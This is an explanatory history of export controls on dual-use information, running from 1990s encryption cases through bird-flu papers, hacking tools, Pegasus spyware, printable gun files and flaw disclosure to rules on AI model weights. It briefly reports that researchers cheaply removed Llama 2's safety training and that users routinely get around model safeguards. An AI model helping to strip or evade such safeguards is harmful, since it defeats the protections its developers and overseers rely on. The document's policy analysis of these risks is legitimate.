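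The ruling lasted less than five months before the court withdrew it, on 30 September 1999, so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed the regulations before that could happen, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the trial judge (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but his renewed challenge ended in 2003 without a ruling on whether they were constitutional.

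Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case over a textbook. Officials told him that he could export a printed chapter containing encryption code but would need a licence for an electronic copy if it included controlled software (*Junger v. Daley*, 6th Cir. 2000). The trial judge ruled against him, reasoning that encryption code was mainly functional. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in April 2000 and held that the First Amendment protects source code, though it accepted that national security could sometimes justify restrictions. It sent the case back to the trial judge because the regulations had changed, without deciding whether the old ones were lawful.

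*Junger* is still precedent in the four states the Sixth Circuit covers. The court held that source code is protected speech but did not decide how much the government may restrict it. Neither appeals court ruled that people have a right to export a finished encryption product.

### From the Munitions List to open export

At the end of 1996, President Clinton transferred control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Its export office, then the Bureau of Export Administration and now BIS, carried out the change in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). Software firms had wanted this move for years, but his order also gave the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, a vote on encryption licences in the committees that settle disputes between departments.

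The new rules let companies export encryption of any strength if it included key recovery, a successor to escrow. For two years, companies could also export 56-bit products without key recovery if they committed to developing it.

Commerce also refused to apply the EAR's exclusion for published information to encryption software in electronic form. That exclusion avoids many conflicts with the First Amendment. The 1996 rules counted posting encryption software online as an export unless the person posting it took precautions against foreign downloads.

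The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) dropped most of these limits in January 2000. Companies could now sell encryption of any strength to private customers abroad, and retail products to foreign governments. They still had to submit products for a technical review, and still could not sell to countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. Anyone could post source code publicly without a licence if they sent the government a copy or its internet address. Later that year the Commerce Department relaxed the rules further for the European Union and eight other countries.

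The publication rule still has an exception for encryption, but it is much weaker than it was. Published encryption software remains subject to the EAR unless its source code is publicly available, in which case neither the source code nor the ready-to-run program made from it is covered. Since 2021 the publisher has had to notify the government only if the code uses non-standard cryptography. The rule's exception for gun files posted online came much later than the one for encryption.

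### Why the government retreated

American firms warned constantly about foreign competition. By March 1996 Trusted Information Systems, a security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, but it had obtained fewer than a tenth of them. When the committee looked at brochures and manuals for some foreign products, it found serious flaws, including a British program that accepted a single-character key. The Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. In 1996 foreign supply was more a future danger than a present one, although a delay in relaxing export controls could let foreign competitors establish themselves.

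Estimates of lost sales were also unreliable. One survey found $160 million in known losses in 1993, while the Business Software Alliance said that $6 billion to $9 billion in revenue was at risk. The National Research Council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. But the trade argument had strong support in Congress. By 1999 more than half of House members had co-sponsored a bill to lift controls on most encryption exports.

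Litigation mattered most for source code. The White House announced its new policy in September 1999, four months after Bernstein's victory and two weeks before the court withdrew the ruling. The new policy let the government avoid a final decision on the old rules. But it also relaxed controls on commercial products, which the judges had not addressed, so fear of the courts cannot fully explain the change.

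Failed enforcement also explains only part of the decision to relax the controls. Officials could not stop people from sharing PGP, but they could control Netscape and Microsoft, which shipped versions with weak encryption for years because the rules required it. The government gave up a control that still worked on the companies with the most customers. Commercial pressure best explains that choice, especially as online shopping made strong encryption useful to ordinary businesses. The FBI got some compensation in the White House's proposal to spend $80 million over four years on a centre to help it deal with encrypted evidence.

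### Whether the delay was worth it

Critics say the controls failed. PGP spread worldwide, major powers already used their own ciphers, and determined users could find strong encryption on the internet. The controls also left Americans with weaker products.

Defenders can point out that the controls were only meant to delay the use of encryption abroad. Over half the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and few foreign firms offered products with encryption built in. Companies mostly bought software from established vendors, so weak encryption in American products left many foreign users with weak encryption. From 1997, a free Australian program restored full-strength encryption to the export version of Netscape's browser, but users had to know about it and install it. The National Research Council agreed that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad,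 but it could not say by how much, because few people used encryption even in the United States, where they were free to buy it.

I would treat these as claims about different targets.

Export controls could slow the spread of finished encryption products, which came from a few large companies with much to lose. The National Research Council also concluded that the controls could not stop knowledge of encryption from spreading. The value of the delay depends on which communications the NSA read in those years, and that remains largely secret.

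Some of the harm from the export rules came later. The rules had also limited the keys that programs used to set up a secure connection, typically to 512 bits for the public-key method, which needs much longer keys than DES. Many websites still accepted these export-grade keys long after 2000. In 2015, researchers showed that an attacker could trick common browsers into using them and then break the connection's encryption.

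## Spyware, gun files and virus research, 2011 to 2021

After 2000, American companies could export most encryption freely, but governments soon had to decide whether to restrict other things that people could easily copy. These included the recipe for a dangerous virus, software for breaking into phones, and computer files for printing a gun.

### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, announced that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but it had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked at universities in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different method. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

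The US National Institutes of Health had paid for both studies. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review the papers before publication. In December the board unanimously advised publishing the conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The health department passed this advice on as non-binding, according to official statements in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The journals voluntarily held the papers back.

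In February 2012, the World Health Organization called 22 people, including both scientists, to Geneva. They concluded that removing details from the papers would not work. Nobody had a system for deciding which laboratories should get the missing details, or for keeping those details secret. A competent virologist could also work out what the editors had removed, because the methods were standard.

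The board met again in March, read revised papers and heard a classified briefing. It now unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some clarifications. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought Fouchier's mutations did not produce a virus that was both airborne and highly lethal. The minority thought they did, and that the paper would help someone misuse the research in the near term.

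The Dutch government had no such board. At a parliamentary debate that month, one member leaned towards following the American board for that reason, and another complained that if six ministers were responsible then nobody was (Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2012)). Van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, recalls that officials saw an export licence as their only instrument. The European Union's dual-use list covered H5N1 and the technology for producing it, so officials treated sending the manuscript to an American journal as an export.

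Fouchier risked up to six years in prison if he published without a licence, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*. He applied under protest on 24 April 2012, the day after officials discussed the research with scientists and security experts at a closed meeting in The Hague. A junior minister, Henk Bleker, granted the licence three days later. *Science* published the paper in June.

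Fouchier's employer went to court over whether he had needed a licence. EU rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, and Fouchier said that he had studied a basic question with published methods. Charatsis sets out the arguments in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government, reasoning that making a virus airborne is a practical goal and that known methods had led to new results. It read the exemptions narrowly because the law exists to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In 2015 an appeal court annulled the ruling but did not decide whether Fouchier had needed a licence, since he had already received one and had nothing to gain from winning.

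American officials did not use export law against either paper. The American exclusion for fundamental research also covers applied work, so an argument about practical goals would have mattered much less in the United States.

Charatsis suggests that the Dutch licence was really meant to hold the paper back everywhere while officials weighed the risks. If so, it succeeded, but officials had no control over the paper after publication. It came out nine months after Fouchier announced his result, and anyone can now read it free online. The dispute also delayed research, because flu scientists voluntarily suspended this kind of experiment from January 2012 to January 2013. Repeating the Dutch procedure for every similar paper would be a large job. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists publish about 100 papers a year about pathogens on the EU list.

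Someone who has read the paper still needs a laboratory to make the virus, and people disagreed about how much skill the work takes. In the Dutch debate, one member cited a virologist who said that no amateur could make the virus in an afternoon. Another replied that Fouchier had told the *New York Times* that it took only a few mutations. The US government moved its review earlier. A March 2012 policy required regular review of federally funded work on the most dangerous pathogens, and in October 2014 the White House paused new grants for experiments that might make flu and two other viruses more dangerous.

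### The attempt to control hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of governments (41 in 2013) that agree by consensus on lists of weapons and dual-use items to control. Each member writes the lists into its own law and decides which exports to license. In December 2013 the group added tools for "intrusion software" to the lists, after reports that European companies had sold surveillance systems to governments that used them against dissidents.

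The group defined intrusion software as a program that evades detection or defeats a device's protections, and takes data or makes the device run an outsider's instructions. The new entries controlled the systems that create, deliver and command such programs, and the technology for developing them, but not the programs themselves. Controlling the programs directly could have made a spyware victim an exporter for carrying an infected phone across a border.

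Security researchers also use that technology. To show a manufacturer that a flaw is serious, a researcher often writes an exploit, a piece of code that uses the flaw to break in. In May 2015 BIS proposed requiring a licence to send controlled items to any country except Canada. A researcher in Ohio might then have needed a licence to explain her exploit to a phone maker in South Korea. The rule on deemed exports would have caused the same problem inside American companies, whose security teams include many foreign nationals.

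BIS received nearly 300 comments. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences. Researchers argued that waiting for permission would leave users exposed while criminals ignored the rule. They also argued that the definitions covered the tools companies use to test their own defences. That autumn, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Japan, which had already adopted the controls, because licences were hard to get in time. In December, 125 members of the House of Representatives asked the White House to step in.

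The Obama administration dropped the draft and went back to the other Wassenaar governments. In 2017 they agreed to exclude technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyberattack, and software that only delivers ordinary updates. The Bureau of Industry and Security put these changes into a new rule in October 2021.

This rule also created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. According to WorldECR's *BIS publishes interim rule on surveillance / cybersecurity products* (2021), it allows exports to most destinations without an individual licence but still requires one for countries that raise national security or weapons concerns. Some of its limits depend on whether the customer is a government and on what the exporter knows about the intended use. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called the exception "highly fact-specific"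 and expected it to help with only a narrow set of transactions. The rule does not cover hacking tools that anyone can download from an open website, because the EAR exclude published software.

The researchers won most of what they had asked for, but the American rule came eight years after the Wassenaar decision. During those years, the Milan company Hacking Team sold spyware to governments under a general export licence from the Italian state. In July 2015 an intruder published its internal emails, customer contracts and source code, and within days criminals were using exploits from the leak. In spring 2016 Italy cancelled the general licence, so the company had to seek permission for each sale outside the EU. Losing the general licence hurt Hacking Team's business but did not affect the code that other people already had.

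### Pegasus and the vendor's hold on its customers

Israel applies the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists, though it is not a member. Its Defence Ministry licenses spyware under the same 2007 law as weapons, in consultation with the Foreign Ministry. A company needs one permission to market a product and another to export it. The best-known Israeli spyware company is NSO Group, whose program Pegasus takes over a phone and copies its messages, photographs and location. Later versions could infect a phone without the owner clicking on anything.

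Governments were eager to buy Pegasus, so Israeli ministers could use export licences to win favours. In January 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Israel had approved a sale to the United Arab Emirates in 2013 to repair relations after Israeli agents killed a Hamas official in Dubai. The newspaper also reported that Mexico and Panama had moved towards Israel's side in United Nations votes after buying the system. Benjamin Netanyahu, who was prime minister for most of that period, denied offering Pegasus to foreign leaders in exchange for political measures. The votes alone are weak evidence of such an exchange, since governments change their votes for many reasons.

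The newspaper's account of Saudi Arabia shows how the leverage worked. NSO cut the Saudis off after their agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, then restored service the next year with the Israeli government's encouragement. In 2020 the Saudi licence expired, and the Defence Ministry refused to renew it because of how the Saudis had used Pegasus. NSO could no longer do routine maintenance, and the Saudi system began to fail. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman called Netanyahu, and the ministry then reversed its decision.

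Israel had this power only because Pegasus needed continual support. The program depended on flaws that the phone's manufacturer did not know about, and each flaw lost its value when the manufacturer repaired it. In September 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, sent Apple a sample of a Pegasus attack, and Apple issued a repair within a week. NSO's engineers had to keep finding or buying new flaws and adapting the program to them. A customer without this support was like an air force that no longer receives new radar data for its fighters, except that the spyware became useless faster than the fighters would.

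NSO could also shut off a customer's access to Pegasus. It said in 2021 that it had ended five customers' contracts after investigating misuse. In this respect Pegasus was more like a hosted service than a weapon delivered to the buyer, although customers ran some of the equipment themselves.

NSO still had to guard its own copy of the spyware. In 2018 Israeli prosecutors charged a former employee with stealing the company's code and trying to sell it for $50 million in cryptocurrency. A thief with the complete code could have used any exploits that still worked, and might have studied the rest of the code to build a rival product.

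Cutting off a customer also did not recover the information already taken from people's phones or stop other companies from selling spyware. In December 2021 Citizen Lab found both Pegasus and a competing product, Predator, on the phone of an exiled Egyptian politician, and thought that Saudi Arabia was probably a Predator customer too.

In November 2021 the United States put NSO on the Entity List, so American firms needed a licence to supply it. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury decides which companies are on the list. It adds a company by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, so any member can block a removal. American law did not control Israel's exports of Pegasus, but NSO used American computers and software, and the listing also frightened lenders and customers. Moody's warned that month that NSO might default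 on about $500 million of debt.

Later in November the Israeli newspaper *Calcalist* reported that the Defence Ministry had cut the number of countries to which Israeli firms could sell such tools from 102 to 37, removing Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Mexico and Morocco. The licences had been useful to Israeli diplomacy for years, and the ministry made such a large cut only under pressure from months of press reports about abuse and the risk of a quarrel with Washington.

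### Files that print a gun

Defense Distributed, Cody Wilson's company in Texas, published designs for the Liberator, an almost entirely plastic pistol, in May 2013. *Cody Wilson, 2A group reach settlement with Feds over 3-D printed gun* (2018) reports nearly 100,000 downloads in two days. The State Department then wrote to Wilson, saying he might have released technical data covered by the Munitions List without permission and telling him to take the files down while it reviewed them. He complied, but people had already posted copies on file-sharing sites.

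Wilson sued in 2015. His lawyers drew on the encryption rulings about code as speech, but lower courts refused to let him republish the files while the case continued. In April 2018 the government still argued that printable guns posed "unique threats to world peace", according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019). By the end of that month the government had agreed in principle to settle.

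Under the final agreement of 29 June, the State Department promised to approve the files for unlimited distribution and to temporarily exclude them from the Munitions List. It also paid $39,581 of the company's costs (WorldECR's *Defense Distributed wins right to publish gun blueprint online* (2018)). The administration was already planning to move most civilian guns from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department, which may explain part of the reversal. The administration had not warned the states, and senators from both parties objected.

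Wilson began offering downloads again in late July. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued, and on 31 July Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, ordered a halt (Fleishman, 2018, *3D Printed Gun Downloads Halted by U.S. District Judge*). The government's lawyers argued that the files were already all over the internet. Lasnik replied in a later order that posting the files openly was still harmful, even if a determined searcher could already find a copy in some remote corner of the internet. Officials had made much the same argument in the 1990s for banning the disk but allowing the book. Within weeks Wilson was selling the files to Americans on memory sticks sent by post, which export law did not forbid.

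In November 2019 Lasnik cancelled the State Department's change to the list, finding that officials had not explained their reversal or given Congress the notice the law required. The move to Commerce took effect in March 2020. BIS had written a rule that keeps these files under the EAR even after publication if they are ready to load into a printer or machine tool and would produce a gun frame, a receiver or a complete gun. Lasnik ordered the files to stay with the State Department anyway, because the states feared that Commerce's control would be weaker. The Ninth Circuit lifted his order in April 2021, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing that kind of decision.

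Anyone in the United States who wants to post such a file on an open website now needs a Commerce licence. The rule makes casual downloading from an American company harder but does little about designs from elsewhere. In 2020 a designer in Germany released plans for the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun that people can make without commercial gun parts. It is far more practical than the single-shot Liberator, and rebels in Myanmar have since built and used it. Because homemade guns no longer require commercial parts, a government that wants to control them has to rely more on controlling ammunition and prosecuting the people who make the guns.

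### Voting on whether to disclose a software flaw

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is the American government's procedure for deciding what to do when an agency discovers a flaw in widely used software. The agency can tell the manufacturer, which will then repair the flaw for everyone, including the country's enemies. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it for spying, which leaves Americans exposed if someone else finds it.

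The White House published a charter for the process in November 2017. The charter gives seats on a review board to the Departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, the Central Intelligence Agency, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the White House budget office. The NSA runs the secretariat, and an official on the National Security Council staff directs the process. Board members weigh four sets of interests.

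| Interest | What the members ask |
|---|---|
| Defence | How many people use the product, how easily could an enemy find and exploit the flaw, and would users install a repair? |
| Intelligence, policing and military operations | How useful is the flaw, and is there another way to get the same result? |
| Commerce | How would it affect relations with industry if people learned that the government had known? |
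| International partnerships | How would it affect relations with other countries? |

An agency that submits a flaw says whether it wants to disclose it or keep it secret. The others normally have five business days to agree or object. If talks do not settle a disagreement, the board seeks consensus and, failing that, decides by majority vote. An agency that loses can appeal to more senior officials through the National Security Council. The charter says disclosure is in the national interest in the vast majority of cases. The board must reconsider each withheld flaw every year. When the decision is to disclose, the government normally aims to tell the manufacturer within seven business days.

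Compared with the dual-use ladder, this procedure brings in more departments at the start and gives each a vote at the first formal stage. Commerce and Homeland Security can speak for the companies and users who would benefit from a repair. But agencies that do intelligence, police or military work hold several seats, and nobody from outside the government has one.

The official figures are too limited to show how the board votes. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in fiscal 2023. Ten of these were cases reconsidered from earlier years, which suggests that the annual review sometimes changes the result. The appendix does not include the number of flaws the board kept secret, so readers cannot calculate the share it disclosed. The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws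 that went through its internal review, but that figure does not show how dangerous the others were or how long the agency had used a flaw before disclosing it.

Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* criticised ODNI for not saying how many of the 39 flaws manufacturers had fixed, and for releasing figures for only one year when it should have published them back to 2018. Agencies can keep some flaws out of the review, for example when a contract with the seller or an agreement with a foreign partner limits what they may disclose. In 2016 the FBI paid for a tool to get into a dead terrorist's iPhone, then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had bought only the use of the tool and not the technical details.

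Keeping a flaw secret is also safe only if the agency can protect its own tools. For years, the NSA had used EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows. After it learned that someone had stolen its tools, it warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. In May, someone used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware worldwide. The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England, where many computers still lacked the patch.

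## Open model weights and the first rule to license them, 2018 to 2025

The controls on spyware and gun files came after people were already using both. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress told officials to look further ahead. The Act requires several departments to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not yet on a control list, and requires the Commerce Department to control them. Officials must consider whether other countries are developing the technology, what a control would do to research in the United States, and whether it would slow the technology's spread abroad. They must also ask for public comment.

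### Why the list caught so little AI

In November 2018 BIS asked for comments on 14 broad categories of technology. One was artificial intelligence, with examples that included neural networks, computer vision and speech recognition. A broad control on AI would have done badly on every test that Congress had set. BIS's examples covered a large part of the software industry, since even ordinary phones use neural networks to improve photographs. The main tools for building neural networks, Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, were free to download, so the EAR's exclusion for published software already applied to them. Chinese laboratories used the same tools and published many of their own results.

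BIS ended up listing one narrow kind of AI software. From January 2020, exporters needed a licence to send any country except Canada certain programs that trained neural networks to pick out objects in satellite and aerial images. In October 2022, BIS turned to the chips that companies use to train large models, because chips are much easier to define and count than software.

Commerce eventually applied the emerging-technology section to AI models. Its June 2026 letter to Anthropic relied partly on the section's power to impose interim controls, as Mayer Brown's lawyers explain on Mondaq.

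### The case for licensing

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of a language model called LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

In 2023, Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, so a dangerous ability may be discovered only after release. They also argued that safeguards are unreliable because users keep finding ways around them, and that other people can soon obtain the same ability by stealing, imitating or downloading the model.

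The paper proposed safety standards for the most capable models, a duty to register and report on them, and some means of enforcement. Under one option, licensing, a regulator would have to approve a model's release, and perhaps its training, as in other dangerous industries. Anderljung and colleagues did not want licensing for the models of 2023, which they thought were too weak to justify the burden. They thought it might be prudent to withhold the weights of later models with potentially dangerous abilities until someone had shown that release was safe. They acknowledged that large companies might use such rules to shut out smaller rivals.

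Later in 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the safety training from Llama 2's chat models using a single graphics chip and less than $200. Meta could not repair the copies that people had already downloaded.

### Marginal risk and the case for open release

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani, Kevin Klyman and colleagues made the case for open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They accepted that a developer cannot monitor or withdraw published weights, but argued that people can study an open model closely, adapt it to their own needs, run it on private data and avoid depending on a few large companies. Their main complaint was that most studies of misuse had tested whether a model could help someone do harm, and few had tested whether it helped more than a search engine or a closed model would.

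Kapoor and colleagues called the extra danger from an open model marginal risk. They defined it as the increase in an attacker's chance of success when the open model is added to everything else available, multiplied by the harm. An analyst who shows only that a model can explain how to grow a virus has estimated the chance of success with the model but not without it. They also asked analysts to describe existing defences and how easily people could defend themselves against any added risk.

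A RAND experiment tested the marginal risk of language models for biological weapons. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest asked teams to plan an attack over seven weeks, some with the internet and a language model and others with only the internet. Experts scored how workable the plans were, and the scores showed no statistically significant difference between the groups. On that evidence the marginal risk was close to zero, even though some of the models' answers looked alarming on their own. But the experiment had few teams, and it tested planning, not laboratory work.

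A test of this kind can also count against open models. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made such images much easier to produce and the victims had few defences. They judged it low for finding flaws in software, partly because defenders can use the same tools.

The test can miss accumulated risk when each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of success and each of five open models adds one percentage point. Each increase is small, but together they raise the attacker's chance to 6 percent. A developer also has to estimate the added risk before release, while users go on improving the model for years afterwards.

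Supporters of open release can answer that this is true of most published science, and that restrictions harm research and competition immediately. Much of the disagreement was about who should have to prove what. Anderljung and colleagues worried about models that did not exist yet, so nobody could have produced the evidence about them that Kapoor and colleagues wanted.

### What the telecommunications agency found

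President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 borrowed a little from each side. It required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold Anderljung and colleagues had suggested as an example. It did not restrict open weights but asked the Commerce Department to study them.

The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy. It asked for public comments in February 2024 and received 332. Some commenters objected to the exercise itself. The Abundance Institute (2024), a think tank that favours light regulation of new technology, complained that NTIA seemed to want to sort models into open and closed categories and attach a level of risk to each, although real models lie along a spectrum.

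NTIA's report, published on 30 July 2024, adopted the idea of marginal risk and compared open weights with both closed models and older technology. It concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks, work out which findings would call for a response, and keep the ability to act on them, for example by limiting access to a particular kind of model.

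The agency declined to recommend any restriction on the open models then available, which was a fair reading of the studies it had. It did not say how much evidence would justify one. But evidence about a model's risks may arrive only after people have downloaded its weights, so the plan depended on officials being able to test new models early.

### Classification 4E091

Less than six months later, BIS issued the first export control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, mainly concerned chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the control list to cover the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS worried that a thief who obtained the weights could copy them and send them anywhere in the world instantly. It did not control open weights, citing the NTIA report.

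The entry covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2024, could do at most about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 25,000 H100s would take about four months to reach the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that no existing model had reached it.

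The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required a licence to export such weights to any country. Its exceptions divided countries into three groups.

| Where the recipient has its headquarters | Treatment of controlled weights |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No licence needed, even to store the weights in a country from the middle group, if the site met security standards |
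| Most other countries, including Brazil, India, Israel and Poland | Licence needed, and BIS would presume denial |
| Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran | Licence needed, and BIS would presume denial; companies from the first group could not use the exception to store weights there |

For weights, the second and third groups of countries differed mainly in whether an American or allied company could keep its own copy there. The rule gave countries in the second group a quota of chips but no similar allowance for weights.

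Companies had until January 2026 to meet the security standards. They had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave through every connection. Any connection through which someone could extract the full weights within six months could offer only a narrow, carefully checked interface. Server rooms could have no windows. These conditions were closer to the rules for storing missiles than to anything BIS had required of encryption companies, and they made sense only because the weights were still secret.

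### One closed model and one open model

Suppose an American company trains a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations, far more than any model with published weights. Its weights fall under 4E091. The company can store a copy in its own data centre in Japan or Brazil without a licence if the site meets the security standards. If a Brazilian bank wants the weights for its own computers, the company must apply for a licence, and BIS will presume denial. The company also needs a licence to store a copy in China, even in its own building. An Indian engineer on its permanent staff in California can work with the weights, because the rule waives the deemed-export requirement for regular employees of American and allied companies.

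The Brazilian bank can still use the model over the internet, as can anyone else unless another law bars them. BIS wrote that it was imposing no new restrictions on such access. It wanted to control where the weights were while letting foreigners keep benefiting from the models' capabilities. Seventeen months later, Commerce took a very different view of hosted access when it wrote to Anthropic.

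Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and said that training the model had taken 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which was below the threshold. Even with ten times as much computing, the model would not have needed a license, because the EAR do not cover published weights. Both the Brazilian bank and a Chinese military laboratory could download the file. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had already built a tool on an earlier Llama model.

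The exemption also covered most models built from open ones. According to the National Law Review, a developer lost the exemption by adding more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations of training, or more than a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. A quarter of Llama's total is about 10^25, so the first figure would have applied if Llama was the most advanced. A company that privately trained Llama with another 10^26 operations would have had a controlled model.

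### A threshold tied to open models

BIS also tied the threshold to progress in open models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) said that a closed model would be exempt from control if it was less powerful than the best open model, even if its training had exceeded 10^26 operations. The exemption reflected the idea of marginal risk, since restricting a model's weights would achieve little when anyone could download a better model.

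The rule's definition of a published model did not require the publisher to be American, so a Chinese company could loosen the American control by posting a strong enough model online.

The rule's text was also narrower than the promise. It exempted a model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model on widely used tests. Engineers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing, so this threshold can fall even as open models improve. Read literally, the rule could have kept controlling an inefficient closed model long after an open one had overtaken it. Developers who were unsure could ask BIS for a ruling. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, supported the framework in its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* but asked BIS to change how it defined controlled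 models in relation to open ones.

### What companies and allies objected to

BIS announced the rule a week before President Biden left office. Nvidia complained that officials had drafted it in secret. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) described the rule as the product of a broad interagency process, and BIS said that it had worked for a year with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies. Both accounts can be true, because officials had consulted each other at length but the rule took effect before the public could comment.

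The allies objected mainly to the country groups. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the first group, although goods and data move freely among all 27. On the day of the announcement, two European commissioners said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland and Israel were in the middle group, even though both get the shorter waiting period for American arms sales and Poland had ordered F-35 fighters.

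BIS could reply that it was judging how well each country could protect the technology, and that a loyal ally can still have weak export controls or poorly secured data centres. But BIS did not publish a score for each country that would have shown Poland where it fell short.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that customers in the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek and argued that American leadership depended on spreading American models as widely as possible, partly because developers learn from how people use them. Supporters thought the danger was giving too much away. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the rule because adversaries wanted both chips and weights for military use.

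Companies were angry mostly about the chip controls. The weights entry cost them little at first, and Cato's point about learning from users applied less to it because foreigners could still use American models over the internet. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, makes the opposite criticism, arguing that BIS set out to control weights and then exempted most of them.

That is true of the models that existed in January 2025, but the entry was a rule for the next generation of closed models. Although it could not stop a developer from publishing a model, a developer planning a closed one would have had to build secure storage before sending it abroad.

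### Eighteen months without enforcement

Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and export risks, reported that officials had called the rule's requirements burdensome. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models.

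4E091 remained in the regulations because a press release cannot repeal a rule. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether Commerce should have notified Congress, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Commerce argued that it had only begun the process of changing the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) rejected that argument in May 2026. GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not final but found that the promise not to enforce the rule was final. Because that promise had suspended the licence requirements for everyone, the law required Commerce to submit it to Congress first.

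The decision did not restart enforcement. A company that wanted to send controlled weights abroad still had to choose between obeying the rule and relying on a press release that a later administration could withdraw.

BIS had tried to resolve this earlier in the year with a final rule, which it sent to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal repeal came on 15 November, in the same document as the new limits on remote use of chips (WilmerHale describes both). BIS replaced the old chip controls but issued no replacement for 4E091.

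### How the evidence has changed

The 2024 arguments relied on the models that researchers could test at the time, and some of the findings have not held up well. The threshold of 10^26 operations was one of the first things to prove unreliable. On 20 January 2025, five days after the Diffusion Rule appeared in the Federal Register, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek's own figures imply that training the underlying model took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold, so a regulator who sorted models by computing power alone would have classed R1 as harmless. Much of R1's skill at reasoning came from a later stage of training that used less computing power.

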